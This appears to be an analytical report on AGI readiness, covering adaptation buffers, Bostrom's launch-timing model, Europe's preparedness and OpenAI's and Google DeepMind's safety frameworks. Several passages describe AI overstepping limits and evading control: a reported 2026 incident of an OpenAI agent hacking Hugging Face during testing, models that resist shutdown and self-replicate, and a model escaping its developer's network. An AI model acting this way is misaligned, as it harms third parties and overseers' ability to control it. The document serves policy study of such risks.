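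A more serious objection is that AI will take a long time to change the world, so there will be time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor expect large economic and social effects to take decades. Companies have to turn a model into products, people have to learn to use them, and institutions have to change their rules, each at its own pace. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they point to air traffic control, which still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century despite the obvious drawbacks.

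*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out both sides of this dispute. Liability, regulatory approval and reorganisation have slowed earlier technologies, but a sufficiently capable AI might solve the problems that slow its own adoption. The evidence so far is ambiguous. People have taken up AI unusually fast, but it has had no visible effect on whole economies. That may mean adoption is slow, or that AI is at the start of a "productivity J-curve", in which gains appear only after companies have reorganised.

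AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the *AI 2027* side, rests mainly on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does research that produces better AI, which then does better research. It predicts that this will begin within two to ten years and lead to systems so capable that arguments based on today's limits no longer apply. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the bottlenecks lie outside the AI. But the Asterisk essay quotes them as saying that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement happens. They also agree there that AI able to do virtually everything top humans can would not be a normal technology if it were built and deployed in the next decade.

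Even if adoption is slow on average, that is a strong objection to premise 4 only for harms that depend on widespread use, such as job losses. It is a weak objection for harms that a few early users could cause, because criminal gangs can try a new model without a compliance department's approval, and AI companies use their own models before anyone else does.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, the ability of a society to absorb shocks and recover from them, which also takes time to build. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives examples such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and planning responses to cyberattacks, and describes current efforts as uneven and largely untested. The dispute here is more about what to prepare than whether to prepare, but it is still a real one, because Narayanan and Kapoor think that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make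 things much worse if AI turned out to be normal.

### The cost of waiting

Even if all four premises are true and the preparations are late, it doesn't immediately follow that people should wait, because they would go without the benefits of AI in the meantime.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the most careful case for taking this seriously. About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year, and AI much smarter than people might be able to prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He therefore compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. If people have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if their risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old, then a launch with a chance *x* of killing everyone increases life expectancy as long as:

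(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. It is only a break-even point for launching now or never, and most of the paper is about whether to launch later, once safety work has reduced the risk. In the simplest version, the best time to wait is:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p*₀ is the chance of catastrophe if the launch happens today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces that chance, *m*₀ is the present death rate (1/40 a year), and *m*₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400 a year). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now.

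For an initial risk of 20 per cent, the formula gives a wait of about eight months if safety work removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, 3.3 years if it removes 25 per cent, and 1.3 years if it removes 90 per cent. The wait is longest at the middle rate because waiting helps little when safety work is very slow, and a short wait is enough when it is very fast. At 25 per cent a year, the best time to launch comes when there is still a nearly 8 per cent chance that everyone dies, and few people would call such a system ready.

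The results depend heavily on the assumptions. If a successful launch added 20 years to people's lives instead of 1,360, the break-even risk in the simple model would fall from 97 to 33 per cent. Bostrom finds that the waits usually remain short, although they get longer if people care less about the distant future or dislike gambling with their lives. More importantly, he considers only the interests of people alive now. He mentions his earlier argument that even very long delays can be worthwhile for someone who also counts future generations, if the delays reduce the risk of extinction.

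Bostrom doesn't claim that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* settles what to do, and he introduces the forum version with a warning that other important factors matter too. Such caveats didn't convince some readers, including one on LessWrong who expected people to quote the paper in favour of acceleration even though its calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. Binder's earlier calculation in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) also found that accepting a risk of a few per cent could easily be rational for humanity, and that selfish decision-makers should accept even more risk.

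Perhaps the main lesson for readiness is that preparing is different from waiting, since preparations finished on time cause no delay. The worse a delay would be, the better it is to start preparing early. This objection therefore supports premise 4's emphasis on time, even though it counts against waiting.

Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until AGI is technically possible and then, in many cases, pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it widely. He expects a "safety windfall" once the system exists, because researchers could study it directly and use it to help with their work. The fastest safety progress might last weeks or months, followed by about a year of slower but still rapid progress.

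If he is right, some of the readiness described in the conclusion can't be achieved until the system exists, though it can be achieved before the system is released. His plan also depends on someone being able to pause. He notes that a leading company could use its lead over its rivals to do so, but that such leads are currently only a few months long. A pause that short would be much more useful if people had already planned how to use it.

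### Alarms that came too early

Warnings about AI have a mixed record. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that many people thought AI would soon be used to manipulate elections, but that this had not happened by September 2025. The harm that flattering chatbots did to some users' mental health, however, surprised almost everyone. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecasts were "eerily accurate" about the technology but, as he conceded, mostly wrong about its social effects.

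Forecasts for AGI have also moved later. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, three of its forecasters had median dates of 2028, 2031 and 2031. By November, according to the Asterisk essay, their medians were 2030, 2035 and 2033.

A few false alarms don't show that preparing is a mistake. If the losses from being unprepared are 50 times the expense of preparing, then preparing is worthwhile as long as more than one alarm in 50 is right. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues believe the losses would be much larger than the expense, though they give no ratio. The ratio probably varies a lot, since stopping a company's main research programme for a year is far more expensive than writing a plan for a cyberattack.

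False alarms also make people stop listening, an effect this sum leaves out. Bostrom lists several ways a pause could backfire. One is that it comes too early, so people think it was pointless and are less willing to pause when it would help. Another is that calls for a pause are ignored and no disaster follows, which discredits the people who gave the warning.

Faster progress makes it necessary to raise the alarm at a lower level of capability, as in the example of the five-hour tasks. That means more false alarms and less trust when there is also less time to respond.

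As a partial solution, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues suggest that governments adopt rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. This would remove the need to predict when a dangerous system will arrive, but someone would still have to predict which capabilities are dangerous, and the election forecasts suggest that this is difficult too.

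### Which premises matter most

The conclusion depends mainly on premises 1 and 4. If the worst possible outcome were no worse for more capable systems, a company could use the same safeguards for every model, and readiness would matter no more for AGI than for weaker systems. If preparations took only a few days, a company could often release a system, see what went wrong, and then prepare.

The argument would be only slightly weaker if Premise 2 were partly false, because people couldn't reverse deaths even if they noticed every error immediately. The case for having everything ready beforehand is much weaker for errors that people can both notice and undo. For those errors, releasing a system gradually and learning from it may be better.

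Premise 3 is the least certain, but the argument could hold without it. Even if safeguards improved exactly as fast as capability over ten years, the right defence against each new model might arrive six months after the model did. Every model would then spend its first six months without the defence it needed.

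## Whether governments and society can be ready

A developer can hold back a model, but it can't install software updates in a hospital or stockpile vaccines. Those defences depend on people who mostly don't work in AI and who may hear about a new model only when the public does.

### Who has to be ready, and for what

Suppose a new model could help an amateur shut down hospital computers. The developer is ready if it discovers this before outsiders do and can stop them from using that ability or stealing the model. Its managers and engineers can do all of this themselves. The developer could also warn the authorities and let hospital security teams use the model first. Bengio and colleagues suggest that governments could encourage AI companies to give defenders early, discounted access.

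A government is ready if someone in it understands the warning and has the power to act on it. That takes staff who understand a technical report well enough to challenge it, and a way to detect attacks as they happen. It also takes laws that establish who may order a network offline or, if the threat is a disease, impose a quarantine. Ministers can hire the staff, but legislatures usually have to grant the emergency powers, and will probably do so more carefully before an emergency than during one.

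In the wider society, hospital managers, water companies, banks and firms that sell synthetic DNA also have to prepare, and much of that work is routine. For cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues' examples include asking for a second proof of identity at login, dividing networks so that malware can't spread, and keeping offline backups so that a hospital can rebuild its systems without paying a ransom. For biological attacks, they list early detection networks, contact tracing and stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics. Most of these measures would be worth having even if AI stopped improving.

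One group's preparations can also fail because another group isn't ready. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work. Similarly, a developer may warn an agency promptly, but the warning is of little use if nobody there can understand it.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between changing an AI system and adapting to it. Adaptation means reducing the expected harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or who has access to it. The paper describes harm as a chain of events in which someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes initial harm, and wider damage follows. A developer's safeguards act on the first two steps, and adaptation acts on the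 other three.

Their example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping to steal its designs. The manufacturer can make the attempt harder by hiding its employees' contact details. It can make success less likely by training them to recognise fake emails and by letting very few people open the most sensitive files. It can also limit the damage from a successful theft by keeping some false documents among the real ones.

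Bernardi and colleagues argue that work on the risks of advanced AI has concentrated too heavily on changing the AI rather than preparing society for it. Climate policy is similarly divided between cutting emissions and preparing for the warming that happens anyway, and about 27 per cent of climate finance goes to preparing.

### The adaptation buffer

Part of their reason is that building a model with a given dangerous ability gets cheaper over time. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. A government that wanted to control every model above a fixed level of ability would have to watch more and more organisations, and eventually perhaps individual citizens.

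Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, compares AI development to a world in which nuclear weapons need less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few large enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to investigate anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks AI is developing this way, although nuclear technology has not. Trying to keep a given AI capability from terrorists forever would therefore become more invasive and less effective every year.

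She proposes instead to use the *adaptation buffer*, her term for the time between when the first advanced models gain a dangerous ability and when that ability becomes widely available. During this period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Governments could help power and water companies rework their security, for example, or pay for vaccines that work against many viruses.

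Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay the spread of the ability, which already happens when companies keep their best models private. The other is to predict the ability earlier, for example through trials of how much a model helps people trying to make a biological weapon. The rest of society can therefore use a developer's capability evaluations to decide when to start preparing, if the developer shares the results.

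### How long the buffer lasts

The lag between private models and openly available ones roughly indicates how long the buffer lasts. Once a developer publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with suitable hardware can run it and nobody can recall it. Toner puts the lag at "months or years", and says that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later.

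The estimate is shorter if it is based on European models, which Negele and colleagues found were six to twelve months behind American and Chinese ones. One European developer, Mistral, publishes some of its models' weights without safeguards. If a developer that far behind published everything it built, the buffer would last no more than about a year. So a plausible range is six months to two years, though neither figure measures how long any particular dangerous ability took to spread.

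The falling cost of training seems less urgent. If the cost falls tenfold every two years, as it did for GPT-3, a model that costs $500 million today will still cost $5 million in four years, which is too much for most criminals. The buffer will therefore probably end when a well-funded developer decides to publish a model, or when somebody steals one. This is some reason for optimism, because a government may be able to persuade a few large developers to wait another year even if it can't watch every small one.

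The estimate leaves out several things that could make the buffer shorter. Attackers could steal a private model instead of waiting for an open one. Meta's Llama leaked online one week after the company began giving it to researchers on request. Attackers may also get past the safeguards on a private model, and a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. But the buffer could start earlier, and so last longer, if developers told somebody what a new model could do before releasing it.

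Governments also have less time to prepare than the full lag before an ability reaches open models. Suppose the lag is nine months, testers need one month to recognise the ability and the government then needs two months to find the money. In the remaining six months, a country that can secure 150 hospitals a month would secure 900 of its 2,000.

AI help with making known pathogens may be the first real test. OpenAI wrote in early 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the buffer for this ability had already begun. If so, and if the buffer lasts six months to two years, it will end by early 2027.

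### Forecasting readiness for 2030

The forecasting platform Metaculus has tried to express readiness as a single number in its *AGI Readiness Index*. The index began with a workshop at The Curve, a conference in November 2024. Participants imagined that AGI would arrive in 2030 and chose three questions to ask an oracle about the world just before then. They discussed the suggestions and narrowed them down to eight.

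Each participant then had ten points to divide among the questions. Metaculus reports that two questions tied for first place. One was whether the law would require companies to follow their frontier safety frameworks, undergo outside audits and be transparent. The other was whether there would be a public list of AI safety incidents. Forecasters estimate the chance of each outcome, and the index is the weighted average of the results, on a scale from −100 to 100.

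The individual forecasts are more informative than the total. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the US government maintain a public list of incidents* (2025) gave a 58.5 per cent chance that the government would be keeping such a list at the start of 2030. That month, forecasters on *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation*, a question by the Metaculus user sandman (2025), gave a 60 per cent chance that some developer would release a frontier model without outside tests for dangerous abilities. By June 2026 the figure had risen to 75 per cent. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Will every frontier AI lab collaborate with at least one other* gave only an 11 per cent chance that every frontier laboratory would be working with at least one other on safety.

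A rough calculation shows how such forecasts become an index. If a certain good outcome scores 100 and a certain bad one scores −100, a good outcome with probability *p* scores:

score = 200 × *p* − 100

The incident list then scores 17, outside testing −50 and collaboration −78, for an equally weighted average of −37. This is only an illustration, since it uses three of the eight questions, leaves out the workshop's weights and mixes forecasts from different months. But it shows how an average can hide one fairly hopeful forecast alongside two gloomy ones.

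The forecasts are also a poor guide to the situation the workshop imagined, because they predict conditions around 2030 whether or not AGI is about to arrive. A government that could see AGI coming might act much faster than usual, or might drop its safety rules to keep up with a rival. Metaculus would have to ask for forecasts that assume AGI in 2030 to learn which response is more likely. Only a few dozen people had answered each of the existing questions, and the two most heavily weighted questions do not cover hospital backups or vaccine stockpiles.

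### Europe's preparations

Negele and colleagues examined Europe alone and concluded that it is not yet ready for a fast transition to AGI. They assessed whether its governments understand what is happening, how strong its position is, and whether its policies would hold up.

European officials often depend on outsiders for technical information because Europe has no leading frontier AI company. Britain's AI Security Institute has built a lot of expertise, but similar bodies on the continent are only starting. The EU's AI Office has a fair number of staff but a narrow mandate and a limited budget. Germany does not take part in some of the main international forums on AI safety.

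Europe has about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, against roughly 75 per cent for the United States, and its start-ups attract 6 per cent of AI venture capital. It has some leverage because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Using that leverage would be difficult, partly because of how Europe's allies might react.

The third weakness, probably the most relevant to an emergency, is that responsibility for AI is spread across many departments of the European Commission and the member states. Defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure are mostly national matters, and member states have no clear way to act together on them. The EU's reliance on consensus also slows it down in a crisis. If an AI-assisted attack hit hospitals in six countries at once, much of the response would depend on each country's own government.

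Negele and colleagues want the President of the European Commission to order an *AGI Preparedness Report*, rather than offering a list of reforms themselves. It would be modelled on the report on European competitiveness that Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, completed in 2024. A politically powerful and technically credible person would lead the work and finish it within months. The report would separate what the EU has to do from what each member country has to do. It would also cover how to gain economically from AGI without losing sovereignty, how to prepare people for job losses and new security threats, and what international rules to aim for. Its authors would present it to the heads of government.

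Asking for a report is modest, but a report would at least make somebody responsible for the whole problem. However, preparing it could use up some of the time Europe has to act.

Much of this assessment is about whether Europe can compete, which is different from whether it could withstand an attack. More data centres would not help a hospital restore its records, but they might help indirectly, because a region with its own leading developers could more easily hire people who understand the technology and get early access to new models.

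Europe already has part of what participants in the Metaculus workshop wanted. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others have signed the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act. The code commits them to reporting serious incidents to the AI Office, which could give officials earlier warning but does not by itself make the incidents public.

Funding for resilience is still small. Britain's AI Security Institute has awarded up to £4 million in grants to protect societal systems, whereas pledges for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, total $500 billion over four years. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of the causes it covers. Bengio and colleagues suggest that resilience is underfunded because everyone shares its benefits, so no single company or agency has enough reason to pay for it.

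### Resilience or restriction

Some people think resilience matters more than any rule about what developers may build or release. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues against drastic restrictions because they are so hard to enforce. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Even so, enforcement was possible only because the weapons need enriched uranium, and software has no equivalent.

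Restrictions also block good uses. Bernardi and colleagues note that removing a model's knowledge of virology might stop a terrorist but would also hinder a student or a scientist working on a cure. A developer's standard also binds only that developer, while a hospital with good backups can recover from a cyberattack whichever model the attacker used.

This is a strong argument for building resilience, but it doesn't show that resilience is enough. In the earlier example, each hospital that improves its security is safer even if the others do nothing. But if nine out of ten suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders, an attacker can go to the tenth. A country that is halfway through its preparations when the buffer ends may therefore have half the protection against one threat and hardly any against another.

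Some people hope that defenders will always have better models than attackers, because the newest ones are private at first. Toner thinks this will help in some cases but shouldn't be the whole plan. Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for unknown software flaws, reportedly stopped attackers from exploiting one in 2025. Biology looks less promising, since a study cited by Bengio and colleagues found that attackers currently have the advantage and that AI may increase it.

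Toner also acknowledges that her proposal has limits. She is pessimistic about how well society would cope if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic upheaval and an international crisis.

She also excludes the danger of an AI system escaping human control. An adaptation buffer exists because only a few careful owners have a dangerous ability at first, and careless or malicious people get it later. If the danger comes from the system's own behaviour, the first copy may be enough to cause harm, so there could be no buffer. Bernardi and colleagues do apply their framework to a gradual loss of control, in which people rely more and more on AI to make decisions. Society might have years to notice and correct that. If a newly trained model broke out of its developer's network, society would not have that time, so the developer would need to have precautions in place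 before the model existed.

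## What a preparedness standard contains and what would keep it meaningful

If society might have no time to adapt to a dangerous model, its developer has to decide beforehand how to respond. Most frontier safety frameworks do this through *if-then commitments*, promises of the form "If a model can do X, we will have protections Y in place, and we will hold the model back until we do." Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

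### How an if-then commitment works

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on weapons. He calls the ability that triggers the commitment a *tripwire*. Suppose someone has a university education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A model reaches the tripwire if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 per cent, of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon.

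The developer of such a model may then release it only in ways that reliably stop a determined person from getting this advice. It must also store the model where terrorists are highly unlikely to be able to steal it. A developer that can't do both must not release the model or even keep it. In practice, it would probably have to pause development when it saw the tripwire was close.

People who disagree about how fast AI will progress can still agree on such a commitment. Someone who expects the ability to appear next year will think the commitment forces developers to build strong protections soon, while someone who thinks the ability will never appear will expect the commitment to require little more than some testing. The commitment also helps companies plan, because one that expects to reach the tripwire in two years knows it has that long to hire security staff.

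The tripwire is different from the test for it. The most direct test would be to give novices a laboratory and the model, ask them to make the weapon, and compare them with novices who had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers might have people work with a harmless pathogen instead. More often they ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on those questions probably can't replace an expert, but doing well doesn't show that it can.

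### The parts of a standard

A complete preparedness standard has six parts. It starts with a *threat model*, which describes who would do what with the AI system, or what the system would do by itself, and how that would cause harm. It then sets a capability threshold at the point where that harm becomes realistic, and specifies an evaluation and the required safeguards. Finally, it names who will judge whether the safeguards are good enough and gives a rule for amending the standard.

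Many companies leave some of these out. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve developers. All twelve had a procedure for updating the policy, but only nine had capability thresholds, and eight had conditions for halting development.

### OpenAI's framework

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has all six parts. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the document, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version when the company classified its model Astra.

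The framework covers only *severe harm*, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A cyberattack that cost $50 billion and injured nobody would not qualify. OpenAI set the threshold this high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. It handles smaller harms in other ways.

An area of ability becomes a *Tracked Category*, which OpenAI tests for most closely, if the risk meets five criteria:

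1. Plausible: someone can describe how frontier AI would lead to the severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could be as large as the definition requires.
4. Net new: nobody could achieve the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of 2021 and no frontier AI.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy could prevent it.

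Three areas qualified, and each has two thresholds, High and Critical:

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
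| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or delivers a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

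A High model makes existing dangers significantly worse, while a Critical model may create an unprecedented one. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it must also have them in place during development. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what the safeguards for Critical models should be, so the framework required it to halt further development until it had.

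OpenAI could confirm the last of these thresholds only in retrospect. Its example of a generation is the step from its model o1 to o3, sped up to four weeks. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that at that pace there would be about three such steps in three months, before anyone could be sure that the pace had lasted, and probably more, since each new model could speed up work on the next. OpenAI intends the threshold only as a backstop and expects to notice the superhuman scientist first.

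OpenAI runs automated tests to find out whether a model has reached a threshold, and it decides in advance which scores would be worrying. It may add slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by outside experts. The biological tests cover five stages of making and using a weapon, from the initial idea to its release. The final determination also involves judgement about all the evidence, so no score is decisive by itself.

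OpenAI also has to consider testing again if it significantly changes how people can use an existing model, for example by publishing its weights. This partly addresses the problem that a model can become more dangerous without becoming more capable. But the requirement covers OpenAI's own changes, so it probably wouldn't apply when a customer lets its accounting agent pay invoices.

The safeguards address malicious users and *misaligned* models, which act in ways people don't intend. For malicious users, OpenAI can argue that the model reliably refuses to help, that monitoring would catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. For a misaligned model, it can argue that the model can't act alone, that it has good values or follows instructions, that people or other AI systems would catch it, or that it lacks the access it would need. OpenAI needs at least one such argument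 for each plausible route to severe harm that it knows of.

An internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive chooses, appoints the group's members for one-year terms. Leadership makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. It can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". A committee of the board can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

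Amendments follow the same route, so the person who decides whether a model meets the standard can also change the standard, unless the board objects. OpenAI has since added more checks. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. The Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, but the document describes no new power to block them.

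### How Google DeepMind's framework compares

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the same parts, but they are often less definite. It also concerns "severe" harm, but does not specify a number of deaths or dollars. Its main thresholds, the Critical Capability Levels, cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels for significant but not severe harm.

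Google DeepMind defines many of its thresholds by the consequences of a model's capabilities. A model reaches the cyberattack threshold when it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". OpenAI's High threshold describes a task, automating an attack, that testers can give a model. They can't observe expected harm as directly, because it also depends on how many criminals there are and how well their targets have prepared. Google DeepMind's threshold follows the risk more closely, but it is harder to tell when a model has reached it.

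Google DeepMind sets *alert thresholds* slightly below its critical levels to give some warning. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how close the danger is and write a response plan. If they conclude that the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may simply be to raise the alert threshold. That is reasonable if the test was too easy, but it also lets the company keep postponing the warning.

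The framework recommends a level of security against theft for each critical level but leaves other safeguards open. Google DeepMind might not choose those until a model reaches the critical level. Once a model does, Google DeepMind requires a *safety case*, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. An "appropriate governance function" must approve the safety case before the model is released, but the framework does not name the people involved. Google DeepMind reviews the framework at least once a year, as OpenAI does with its own.

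Outsiders can therefore see who at OpenAI is responsible for a decision, which is harder at Google DeepMind. It is less clear whether OpenAI's more explicit rules also constrain it more, since its leadership makes so many of the final decisions.

### Five conditions

A standard can have all six parts and still protect nobody. As systems change, it stays meaningful only if it meets five conditions:

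1. *Relevant*: the threshold tracks the risk.
2. *Recognisable*: people can tell when a system has reached the threshold.
3. *Sufficient*: the safeguards would lower the risk enough.
4. *Timely*: the safeguards apply before harm can occur.
5. *Binding*: the company keeps the standard when doing so is costly, and changes it only by rule.

These conditions are only one way to organize the question. They don't come from any law or company framework.

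Suppose a riverside town decides to close its floodgates whenever a gauge at the bridge shows that the water has reached four metres. The rule is relevant if high water at the bridge usually comes before a flood, but not if the town mostly floods from its drains. It is recognisable if someone can read the gauge, even at night. It is sufficient if the gates are tall enough to hold back the flood, and timely if the town can close them before the river overflows. It is binding if the mayor closes the gates even on market day, when traders complain, rather than altering the gauge to avoid closing them.

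The town may flood if any of these conditions fails. If each had a 90 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold only 59 per cent of the time. An AI company's conditions probably aren't independent, because a company in a hurry may shorten its tests, accept weaker safeguards and reinterpret its rules at the same time.

Relevance comes first because the other conditions are worth little without it. A perfect test for the wrong ability may even do harm by making people feel safe. A standard can lack relevance because it has no threshold for a danger or sets the threshold at the wrong level. Critics have accused version 2 of OpenAI's framework of both faults.

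### Persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's framework had a category for persuasion. Its Critical threshold described a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. Version 2 dropped the category and doesn't include persuasion in its *Research Categories*, which cover risks that OpenAI wants to study but that don't yet meet its criteria.

OpenAI says that the risks of persuasion do not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of them need society-wide solutions. For example, it supports state laws on labelling AI-made content. It also bans the use of its products to manipulate political views and investigates people who misuse them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds that the company will handle persuasion partly through its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave.

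Thezvi calls this unpersuasive. He suspects that the real obstacle was the requirement that harm be "instantaneous or irremediable", which Meta proposed first. He agrees that there is less need to prepare for harm that people can stop once it has started, but he objects that a sufficiently persuasive model could convince them not to stop it. If a chatbot talks a million people into a worthless investment, the police can normally warn the next million. The warning won't work if the chatbot has also convinced those people that the police are lying.

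The critics don't all agree. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, approves of the change but is otherwise harsh about version 2. Its author worries somewhat about models that manipulate and deceive, but less about models that change people's opinions, which was OpenAI's old concern.

Google DeepMind has kept a threshold for harmful manipulation, which it labels exploratory. Like OpenAI, it thinks that this kind of harm is fairly slow and that society can defend itself. It recommends less stringent security for that reason, but still covers the risk. That seems better than leaving the risk out, because Google DeepMind will at least keep testing for the ability and may notice if the harm becomes faster or harder to defend against. Of the twelve developers that METR compared, only Google DeepMind and Nvidia listed persuasion or manipulation among the threats they covered.

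OpenAI's view is plausible for the chatbots of 2025. Thezvi's argument is about much more persuasive models, the kind a standard written in advance is meant for. Even someone who doubts such models are coming might want persuasion to be a Research Category, since that would commit OpenAI to little more than studying it.

OpenAI's Model Spec is a useful description of how models should behave, but a preparedness standard also has to set out what the company will do when they don't. OpenAI revised the Spec in October 2026 and made human agency one of its five core values, meaning that models should help people make their own decisions. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company admitted that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text.

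### Harm that builds up slowly

The "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion affects more than persuasion. If AI helped criminals carry out 100 million extra frauds over five years, at an average cost of $3,000 each, the total would be $300 billion, enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But OpenAI could reasonably conclude that the risk fails the criterion, because no single fraud would be severe, the losses would accumulate gradually, and banks could refund some of the victims.

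Karnofsky gives the best defence of leaving such cases out. He writes in the Carnegie Endowment paper that if-then commitments are mainly for risks where prevention is feasible and important. Harm that builds up over many small incidents may be too hard to anticipate, and people may do better to watch for it and react. For example, after a large number of frauds, banks will know much more about how criminals use AI than anyone could have guessed in advance.

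This is convincing as long as someone is watching and can still react. It works less well if people come to rely on AI for decisions so gradually that nobody knows when to object, and they forget how to make the decisions themselves. The criterion might cover that case, because slow harm counts if it is irremediable. But OpenAI would have to foresee that nobody could repair the damage, and gradual harm may look repairable for years.

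A company could also base an if-then commitment on reported harm instead of a model's test results. For example, it might promise to restrict a feature once reported losses from fraud exceeded $1 billion a year. Such a rule would take effect too late to prevent a pandemic, but it could work well for fraud.

### Autonomy

Version 1 also had a category called Model Autonomy, which OpenAI divided into three in version 2. AI self-improvement became a Tracked Category. The other two became Research Categories: *long-range autonomy* (the ability to carry out something like a whole cyberattack without human direction) and *autonomous replication and adaptation* (a model's ability to copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire the resources to keep running).

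OpenAI's two main reasons were that different abilities need different tests and that the threat models for the two Research Categories were not yet mature enough. It promised more research and said that both might qualify later. In the meantime, OpenAI still addresses autonomy in the framework. It notes that a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy might get past the company's own controls, and it requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity.

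Thezvi replied in 2025 that autonomy was already emerging quickly, and that defending only against moves one can describe in detail was doomed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is more favorable, and describes the attention to misaligned models inside the company as a big improvement on version 1. But its author could not tell whether long-range autonomy would trigger any safeguards, or when OpenAI would measure it. Only the cybersecurity category clearly requires protection against misalignment, so a model rated High in self-improvement could lack that protection.

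In July 2026, fifteen months after OpenAI published version 2, one of its autonomous agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI reported in November that it had since cut its frontier models off from the live internet during training and was monitoring all internal uses of these models that involve tools. Its list of categories didn't change as quickly. iXBT's September report on the company's plans for outside audits, *OpenAI предложила правила внешнего аудита безопасности своих моделей* (2026), lists the same three categories, with tests for misalignment as a separate item.

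Tracking autonomy might not have prevented the hack. Hacking was already a Tracked Category, and the failure may have had more to do with weak controls than with a missing threshold. But the framework had described something similar in 2025, which weakens the claim that the threat was too poorly understood to plan for. As systems increasingly act on their own, long-range autonomy now seems the most serious omission from the tracked list.

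### Where the thresholds sit

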